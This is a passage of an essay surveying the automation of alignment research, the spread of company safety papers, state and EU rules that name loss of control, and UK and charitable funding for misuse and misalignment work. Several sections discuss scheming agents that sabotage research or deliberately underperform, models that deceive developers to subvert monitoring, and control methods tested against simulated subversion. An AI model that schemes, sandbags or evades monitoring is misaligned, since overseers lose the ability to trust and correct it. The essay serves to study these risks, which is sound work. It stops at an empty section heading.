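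The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing, and the graders found their early hypotheses reasonable. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. The one working on personas planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

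Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, the grades were low enough that a modest bias would not change the conclusion, and the team saw most of the same faults when it repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models are more likely to change the result, and the team plans to test some.

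The two studies are compatible. When Opus 4.8 received a score after each half-hour of training, it could try many methods and keep the best. When it had to decide what counted as a good answer, it gave up on promising ideas too early. The AI reviewer's rejections suggest that developers might eventually train agents on such reviews. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

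David Africa, who graded the personas paper, projects in his middle case that by mid-2027 people will be able to hand over open-ended experimental work in machine learning to AI, but not a full research project.

### Why conceptual research is hard to hand over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that automation is most promising where people can check the results. Some research aims to improve a number, such as the share of jailbreaks that a model resists. Most experimental science is harder to score, but researchers can test a theory's predictions, and over time they have reached a good deal of agreement. Conceptual research, such as working out which threats to plan for or developing an approach that nobody can try yet, can't be tested this way when people need to judge it. They can only think and argue about the answer, and Carlsmith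 considers people's record at this, in philosophy for instance, much weaker.

He is still fairly hopeful. He thinks it is probably much easier to build a safe system that matches the best human alignment researchers than to align a superintelligence, so people should aim for that first. He also expects this to take mainly experimental work. Automated experimenters could then help with conceptual research by testing ways to check its quality. For example, they could study whether a debate between AI systems helps a human judge, or look for signs inside a model that its work is untrustworthy.

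Companies have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems anyway, since they also want AI systems to do biology and AI development. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that AI developers can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to speed up AI development before they can do the conceptual part of alignment.

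Agents could also mislead people without scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how agents might produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that the next model is safe. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, so many studies may provide less evidence than they seem to.

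Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million (0.3^10). Now suppose all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they will all miss the scheming if the assumption is false. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, however carefully the agents carried out each study.

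The agents doing the research may themselves be misaligned. A scheming agent could sabotage the work or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first capable automated researchers would not be either. If they were scheming, he would first look for another plan, and at most use them temporarily for research that people could check very thoroughly. Developers therefore need good tests for scheming before they rely on these agents.

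### What people should do first

The Anthropic study weakens the case for some early work. When a failure already has good benchmarks, agents can try about 150 training methods against it in two days. A researcher who plans to spend a year devising such methods could leave much of that work until later or give it to agents now.

If automation succeeds, early human effort is best spent on ways to check what the agents produce. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues want a way to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that models do not recognise as a test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers know the right answers. They also propose an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another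 team tries to find them. Researchers can start all of this work with current models.

If automation fails on conceptual questions, the case for starting early still holds, because extra staff may not be able to make up for some of the lost years. A researcher does not need to know whether automation will fail. If agents have a 70% chance of making a piece of conceptual work redundant, the work keeps about 30% of the value it would otherwise have, and more if it also helps people judge the agents' research.

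Waiting would also compress the research into a dangerous period. Carlsmith expects any AI system able to escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research too, so developers will probably have such help for at least a while before they lose control. But that time may be short, and agents cannot speed up every experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each test of a remedy would also take days.

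The argument for waiting applies at least as well to much of the work on misuse. Agents do best on research that can be scored quickly, and classifier research can be. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces one kind of jailbreak, as well as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. Carlsmith also expects research in areas like cybersecurity to be easier to check than conceptual alignment research. Anyone who would leave alignment to AI systems because they will be cheaper should therefore be even more willing to leave safeguards to them. The main reason for people to work on safeguards now is that dangerous misuse may become possible before the agents are good enough to prevent it.

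Research agents could also bring the dangers of both misuse and misalignment closer. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving the company's researchers several weeks. If agents speed up AI development before they can do conceptual alignment research, people will have less time for the work that most needs them.

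## What companies' incentives and legal duties pay for

What people outside the AI companies should research depends partly on what the companies will do without them. A common claim is that companies will pay for safeguards against misuse anyway but neglect alignment. If a model helps someone carry out a terrorist attack, its developer faces lawsuits, lost customers and hostile legislators. If the developer makes no progress on aligning systems that don't exist yet, it loses nothing this year. Greenblatt used the first half of this argument in 2023. If both halves are right, misuse could be a poor choice for an independent researcher even if it is the earlier risk.

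### Eighty papers from three companies

Published papers are one way to check what safety research companies fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It excludes work on fixing systems already in use, protecting models from theft, and making society more resilient.

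A paper qualified if one of the companies published it on its website, or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The team searched the websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles containing certain terms. The first version of the study missed some papers because of an error in the program, and the team issued a corrected version with 80 papers in September 2024. They sorted these into 11 categories by title and abstract, choosing the best fit when a paper matched several, and used a language model to check the sorting.

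The table gives their counts and their predictions of how much effort companies would put into each kind of research over the following few years.

| Kind of research | Papers | Share | Predicted company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% | Remains substantial |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Remains substantial |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Remains substantial |
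| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Remains substantial |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Rises somewhat |
| Deliberately flawed models | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Rises somewhat |

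These counts do not show that misuse research dominates. The only category mainly about misuse is unlearning, which has two papers. Robustness includes defences against jailbreaks, but also research on keeping models from failing in unfamiliar situations. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, some that would help a criminal and some that would help a misaligned system escape oversight. Even if every paper in these three categories were about misuse, that would be 21 of the 80, or about 26%. The two largest categories contain 50 papers, and much of that work is about getting models to do what people want or finding out what goes on inside them.

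Research on misuse and misalignment overlaps, because training on human feedback also teaches models to refuse to help with crimes. Delaney and colleagues did not sort the papers into these two categories, and anyone who does so afterwards has to make many arbitrary choices.

The companies published plenty of alignment research in a broad sense, but little on the possibility that a capable model might work against its developer. The four categories most directly concerned with a model that has bad aims (power-seeking, honesty, deliberately flawed models and control) had seven papers in total, or about 9%.

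### Which research a company has reason to do

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives to explain the pattern and to allow for research that companies don't publish. A company might do safety research to protect its reputation with customers and potential staff, to comply with regulation, or to make its products more useful. They left out the values of a company's leaders and employees. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear which research that concern would lead them to do. Commercial pressure might also grow as more money came to depend on AI.

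Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot far better at working out what a user wants and reduces embarrassing and possibly illegal answers. These benefits come mostly from the methods that already work. Debate, another approach in the same category, has two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. It may matter more once models are better than people at a task, but it was years from being useful in a product, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods with quicker returns.

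Robustness has an obvious market because a hospital or a carmaker will not buy a system that behaves unpredictably. Honesty has one too, since customers want to rely on a model's answers. The market for interpretability is less obvious because customers hardly notice it, but it helps a company recruit researchers and might eventually help engineers build better models. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, so they may reflect that company's history more than incentives all companies share.

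Research on power-seeking has much weaker commercial support. A model that manages a supply chain has to plan and pursue a goal persistently, and a method that suppresses power-seeking might make it worse at both. Studying deliberately flawed models can cost a company money, because publicity about a model trained to deceive people may alarm customers and encourage regulation. If the research shows that a product could be dangerous, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent when something goes wrong. When a failure arises from interactions between several companies' systems, nobody may be able to tell who was at fault, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

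Companies' incentives therefore divide alignment research itself, rather than separating it from misuse research. Companies have good reasons to do alignment work that improves what they sell now, and much less reason to do work that doesn't. Misuse work divides in a similar way. A company benefits from a refusal that keeps it out of the news, but it gains much less from research on how society could cope with a dangerous open-weight model released by somebody else.

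### What the counts leave out

The study's largest weakness is that it covers only published papers. Companies may withhold research that would help competitors or foreign governments, and some researchers never write up their results. These omissions affect some categories more than others. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks may help attackers get round it, so Delaney and colleagues suspected that robustness was less neglected than its ten papers suggested. The true share of misuse research could be well above the share in the table.

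The number of papers is also a poor measure of the number of people or the amount of computing behind them. Counts in the small categories depend heavily on how the team searched for and sorted papers. Google DeepMind had studied cooperation between AI systems for years, but some of its papers, such as *Melting Pot 2.0*, didn't have the search terms in their titles, and others had first authors from elsewhere. The zero for interactions between AI systems therefore doesn't mean that nobody at the companies worked on them. An experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function appears in the discussion of power-seeking, although it overlaps with work on deliberately flawed models. Moving one or two papers would change the smallest shares a great deal, but not which categories are large.

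The paper also covers research only up to July 2024, before companies sold agents that could work for hours without supervision. Some later work fits its predictions. The 2025 anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research is largely about honesty, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up. But the study also included a model trained to sabotage another, which fits less well with their prediction for deliberately flawed models. Anthropic has also published the designs and failure rates of its jailbreak classifiers in some detail, although robustness was the kind of research most likely to stay secret. These examples show that companies will sometimes publish work that seems to go against their interests, but they cannot show whether the shares have changed.

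Companies' incentives have changed since AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, because a company can now lose money when its own model misbehaves. Monitoring agents is now a matter of product safety in a way it was not in 2024. Researchers who want to avoid work that companies will do anyway should therefore not rely on old lists of neglected topics.

### How a grant can replace a company's own spending

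When a charity funds safety work that a company would have paid for anyway, the company can spend less on it, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on monitoring for dangerous requests to avoid scandals and lost customers. A charity then pays outside researchers to do $3 million of the same work and gives the company the results. All else equal, the company now needs to spend only $7 million. Total spending on monitoring is still $10 million, and the charity has in effect given the company $3 million, which it may use to make its models more capable.

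The company will seldom cut its spending by the full amount of the grant. The work that a grant really adds is:

added work = grant × (1 − share the company would have paid for anyway)

An excellent project can be a poor use of charitable money if a company would have paid for most of it anyway. If a company would have paid for 80% of a safeguards project, a $1 million grant adds only $200,000 of work. If it would have paid for 10% of an alignment project, the same grant adds $900,000. The safeguards project would have to do four and a half times as much good per dollar for the two grants to be equally valuable. These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows them precisely.

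If a company would have built a safeguard two years later without a grant, the grant provides two more years of protection, which is worth a lot if the danger arrives in that time. If the company would have built it within a couple of months, the grant adds almost nothing. So the case for funding misuse work early depends on how soon the company would act, and we can't infer that from misuse being the nearer risk.

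Crowding out is also weaker when outside work changes what companies are willing to do. When a safeguard becomes much cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did, a company may screen more conversations, and a smaller competitor may adopt a published method that it would never have paid to develop. Delaney and colleagues described a similar possibility for control, the techniques for using a model safely even if it is misaligned. No company had published a paper on control in the period they studied, but they saw no commercial obstacle and expected companies to take it up if outsiders first demonstrated that it worked. Funding such a demonstration would lead companies to spend more of their own money on control.

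Another reason safety evaluations need some outside money is that companies have an interest in tests their models can pass, so they may design them too leniently. Paying an independent tester only partly solves this, since testers may get more business if they are easy to satisfy. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and philanthropists might usefully support evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them. For the same reason, someone who takes a safeguards job at a company can contribute something the next applicant might not, by rejecting fixes that improve the test score without reducing the danger.

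### What companies have promised to do

A company's written safety policy is more recent evidence of its priorities than the paper count. Twelve companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%.

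The policies mostly address categories of risk that companies had already identified, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues found the planned safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research directions instead of measures they would put in place.

This only partly supports the claim that companies give less attention to misalignment. A company can promise to install a classifier because it knows how to build one, but nobody has a reliable method for detecting a scheming model, so listing research directions may be the most accurate thing the company could write. Still, a promise to do research is easier to neglect than a promise to install something, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the company has done enough.

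The scores measure written commitments, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what companies do. A company could do a lot of alignment research and mention none of it, or write an ambitious policy and ignore it. The criteria also come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores were to be expected.

### The risks named in four legal texts

Recent rules in Europe, California, New York and Illinois all list loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks. If the law made companies responsible only for misuse, it would widen any gap left by their commercial incentives.

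Developers of the most capable models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must always assess four risks. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code mentions misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control.

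For each risk, the company must describe how harm could occur, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may release the model only once it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying that judgment.

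None of this requires companies to do alignment research. The code's preamble encourages them to advance the state of the art, but its commitments require them to use methods that are already at the forefront. Under the code, 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, which is enough time to test a model thoroughly but far too little to invent a new way of detecting models that scheme.

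The rule about release comes closest to requiring research. A company that found an unacceptable risk of losing control, and knew of no method to reduce it, would have to develop one or keep the model off the market. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them and include a safety margin, but it could still make them lenient enough for its existing methods to meet.

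California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, concerns what it calls catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in at least one of three ways:

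- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item covers less misuse than it first appears to. On a plain reading, it covers an agent that attacks a hospital's computers, whether or not somebody told it to. It does not seem to cover a hacker who supervises the model closely throughout the attack. On cyberattacks, then, the law addresses models acting alone, whoever started the attack, much as Ngo recommended. The EU code is broader because it also includes making attacks easier for people.

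Large developers in California must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. The plan must explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, and how they handle risks from using the model inside the company, including the risk of it evading oversight. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company can meet all of these duties without doing any new alignment research.

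The law also requires companies to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Companies must report such cases even if nobody was hurt. This may be the law's most useful provision for misalignment, because it could reveal evidence from ordinary use that laboratory tests cannot supply.

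New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Act defines catastrophic risk consistently with California's law, so its definition also includes evasion of control, alongside weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same provision as California's on models that deceive their developers. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, their main duties are to publish a plan, assess the risks and report on them.

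Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It uses the same three-part definition but, unlike the other two states' laws, requires large developers to pay an independent auditor each year from 2028 to check whether they have substantially complied with the Act. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The audit does not cover whether the company has made any progress on alignment.

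### Whether the duties will lead to research

The fines are too small to make much difference by themselves. All three state laws apply their heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for later violations is less than 0.6%. A company is more likely to respond to bad publicity, or to the worry that a broken promise will count against it in a lawsuit.

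It is also hard to hold companies to plans they write themselves, because they can make vague commitments. A promise to explore promising directions, for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a specific test for scheming. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions such as pausing development. Legal penalties could encourage more of this language, particularly on loss of control, where companies are least sure what they will be able to do.

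The reporting duties may likewise discourage some research. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never looks for deception in its own use of a model will have little to report. Delaney and colleagues saw the same problem with deliberately flawed models, because knowing about a danger could make a company more liable for it. The law partly addresses this by requiring companies to have a plan for identifying incidents. Whether that is enough will depend on how closely regulators, and auditors in Illinois, examine the plan.

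Auditing may also draw people away from research. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. Specialists in evaluations could soon have the option of well-paid auditing work instead of developing better evaluations.

Under the European code, a research grant could lead to company spending instead of replacing it. The code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research rather than common practice. If a grant-funded outside group published a clearly better way to tell whether a model was scheming, companies that had signed the code would have good reason to adopt it, even if it didn't improve their products.

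A regulator can expect companies to use a safety method only if it works well enough. That favours research on tests, monitoring and other things that a company could install within a few years. It does much less for the long theoretical work that Soares and Wentworth had in mind, because a company can't sell a partial theory of how minds form concepts or be required by a regulator to use one.

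## How the UK AI Security Institute and other funders divide their money

Governments and charities can pay for research that no company could sell. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government that works on both misuse and misalignment. In June 2026 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its overview of its work lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and control, but does not show how the budget is divided among them.

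### The change of name in 2025

The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it on 14 February 2025. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious security risks. All the examples it gave were of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

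Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the announcement that the institute's work would not change, although the list of examples, read alone, could suggest that Britain had put misuse first. Ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle 2025), a written statement to Parliament, raised the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The institute's next actions fit that statement better than the list of examples.

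### How the institute divides its staff

In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described three teams working on that gap. The Safeguards Analysis team worked to counter misuse, including of open-weight models. The Control team looked for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. It tested these methods by having other researchers simulate a model that tries to get round them. The Alignment team worked on making models that would not try to get round such methods.

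The institute wanted both control and alignment research because it expected control to stop working reliably once models became too capable for human auditors to check. It also pointed out that developers do not design misuse safeguards to resist a model that deliberately subverts them. This limits how much safeguards research can help with misalignment, even where work on the two risks uses the same kind of monitor.

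Other teams measure dangerous abilities. The chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine-learning researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the team planned to "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over the following twelve months. That October the institute published a test of one safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models. The method worked without much damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. A separate team tests how much models can help with cyberattacks.

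Some of these teams' work covers both risks. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a law firm's summary of the institute's 2025 plans, lists cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse as separate subjects. A fourth, autonomous systems, covers both misuse that escalates out of control and harmful action by the systems themselves. The institute's Red Team published an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in February 2026, and two months later an update on testing whether models would sabotage safety research. A count of the institute's staff by risk would therefore have to include the Red Team under both.

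In early 2026 the AI Security Institute was also hiring for a new team to study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI agents. The institute wrote in the job advertisement that models of such risks were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, and that practical remedies were underexplored, especially outside traditional alignment and control research. The institute works on all of these subjects, so its comparison is good evidence that less is known about losing control of AI agents. It is weaker evidence that the subject gets less effort, because specialists had studied weapons and hacking for decades before there were AI agents to study.

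### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's largest known grant programme, the Alignment Project, is entirely about misalignment. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences.

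The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Other grants support economists who study what an AI system should remember or forget and physicists at Stanford whose training method is meant to make it easier to predict what sort of model it will produce.

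Much of this is work that companies have little commercial reason to do. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to do little research on systems that are safe by design, which is how LawZero describes its own. The grants therefore probably add more research than the same money would if spent on better chatbot training.

The 41 shortlisted projects that were not funded would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. Some may have been too weak to fund, but the number suggests that alignment research was short of money as well as people. The institute had planned a second round for summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

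The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse. To avoid crowding out other funding, the fund requires that applicants propose research that would not happen without the money. The institute has also funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI.

Weapons research is hard to outsource. The biology job requires high-level security clearance, for which applicants normally need about ten years' residence in Britain, while a mathematician abroad can work on alignment without seeing anything secret. A sensible funder would therefore keep more of its misuse work in-house even if it valued misuse and alignment research equally. The size of the institute's alignment grants thus doesn't show that it cares more about misalignment.

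### The British budget of October 2026

The government's later spending went mainly to biological and cyber threats. In the October 2026 Budget, the institute received an additional £120 million, nearly two years of funding at its earlier rate. The table combines figures from two summaries, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
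|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Both misuse and misalignment |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding and reducing weaknesses in the country's computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence |
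| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |

The biosecurity initiative and the two cyber programmes add up to £295 million, about 11 times what the Alignment Project awarded. But most of that money will pay for defence, not for research on AI models. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which should help with an outbreak whether or not AI was involved. Better cyber defences would also stop some attacks by a misaligned agent. If only a tenth of the £295 million counts as protection against AI misuse, that is about £30 million, close to the Alignment Project's total.

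### Charitable grants

Charitable funding for alignment has been small by comparison. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The first round of the Alignment Project was roughly three times as large. Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, is now called Coefficient Giving.

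Open Philanthropy was already planning to expand. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, it offered $40 million for 21 areas of technical research, including experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It had also given $25 million for benchmarks of how well AI agents do realistic tasks, more than twice the 2024 figure for alignment and oversight. Such benchmarks can help researchers judge either misuse or misalignment risk, so how much Open Philanthropy appears to spend on misalignment depends partly on how the benchmarks are classified.

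The same problem arises with Coefficient Giving's support for biosecurity. A grant for faster vaccines protects people from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and only some of those attacks would involve AI. Counting the whole grant as spending on AI misuse would make misuse look much less neglected than it is, but leaving it out would ignore a real defence. A funder deciding between the two risks would do better to ask how each grant would affect an AI-assisted attack.

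### What 53 specialists thought was worth funding

How much funders spend does not show where more money would do the most good. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists a version of this question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, about half of them from universities.

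Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. For importance, the statement was that solving an area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the averages:

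promise = average importance × average tractability

The table gives the top six areas, plus the control of untrusted models, which came fifteenth. The highest possible score is 25, and the numbers in brackets are how many people rated each area. The last column is a rough sorting by risk and was not part of the survey.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
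| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Both |
| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Misuse |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Mostly misalignment |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Both |
| Tests of cyber ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Mostly misuse |
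| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | Both |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | Misalignment |

Neither risk comes out ahead in the ratings. Weapons tests, which only three people rated, scored 0.03 points higher than deception tests. If one of the three had rated their importance one point lower, weapons tests would have fallen from second place to fifth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and they describe the results as directional. Different people rated different areas, so a high score may mean that a research direction is good or that it was rated by a few enthusiasts who work on it.

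Six of the respondents' top ten research areas concerned better tests of dangerous abilities, though only one of these, finding hidden abilities, had more than seven ratings. The five areas on which respondents agreed most closely all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. Traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five volunteered that a lack of money for talented people was the main obstacle.

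However, the wording of the questions favours this sort of work. A project that needs ten years cannot score well if respondents have to judge it over two. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. Several kinds of computer security also scored lower for tractability than for importance. Protecting the systems through which people reach a model, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for such areas.

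Under the survey's threshold for severe harm, research that might prevent an attack with 200 deaths and research that might prevent human extinction can both score 5 for importance. The scores therefore cannot test the view that misalignment research should be favoured because the possible catastrophe is larger. The survey also did not ask how much money each area already had. Respondents may have allowed for this when they judged what an extra $10 million would achieve, but it is impossible to tell how many did.

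### Counting the people in the field

Staff numbers might be a better guide to neglectedness than opinions. A September 2025 estimate put the field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is based on guesses of how many people worked on AI safety at each of 70 organisations.

The list gives each organisation one category, so all 40 Anthropic staff on it are under interpretability, though the company also trains classifiers and studies misaligned models. AI security, the category closest to misuse, has 21 people and AI control has 11, but hundreds of others work for organisations that do several kinds of work. The largest group studies language models, including topics relevant to both risks, such as alignment, robustness and jailbreaks. Dividing the 600 people between misuse and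 misalignment would require asking them how they spend their time, and some could not answer. For example, a researcher who builds a monitor for AI agents may not know whether it will first catch a criminal or a scheming model.

The total is also rough. The list puts the AI Security Institute's technical staff at 50, about half the number the institute reported the following year, and it includes one organisation twice. A commenter who worked in academia thought it missed many researchers who do safety work outside safety organisations. The list also leaves out most of the biologists and security engineers whose ordinary jobs help prevent misuse.

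### Which risk is more neglected

Which risk gets less attention depends mostly on whose work counts. Among self-described AI safety researchers, the evidence does not show that either risk gets less. If biosecurity and cyber defence count too, misuse almost certainly receives more public money, at least in Britain. An extra £1 million would increase the Alignment Project's funding by nearly 4%, but would increase the £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence by about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since AI companies also pay for a good deal of alignment research, and much of the £295 million would be useful even without AI.

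Future effort also matters, and governments tend to fund defences against dangers they can already see. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the October 2026 package to concern over recent security incidents, some of which AI models caused during testing. The £40 million for rogue agents suggests that misalignment can attract public money too, once it has visibly caused trouble. So neither risk as a whole is certain to be ignored until it is too late.

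Research on failures that nobody has yet observed has less support of this kind. In the 2025 list, only about a dozen current staff, or 2% of the technical total, work at organisations devoted mainly to theoretical alignment research. The true number of theorists is higher, because some work elsewhere and the Alignment Project has since funded more of them. Still, theory is much more clearly neglected than misalignment research as a whole. It may be neglected for a good reason, since the specialists in the survey doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years on some of the hardest alignment problems. A funder of such work would have to commit money for more than two years and accept that the work may produce nothing.

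## Biosecurity specialists and AI misuse

Much of the public money that protects people against AI misuse goes to biosecurity, a profession that was preparing for epidemics and biological attacks long before chatbots could answer questions about them. If biosecurity specialists can deal with the biological side of misuse, AI researchers have less reason to leave alignment research to work on it. These specialists have already worked with AI developers to repair the software that screens DNA orders and to measure how much language models help novices in a laboratory.

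### The gap in DNA screening

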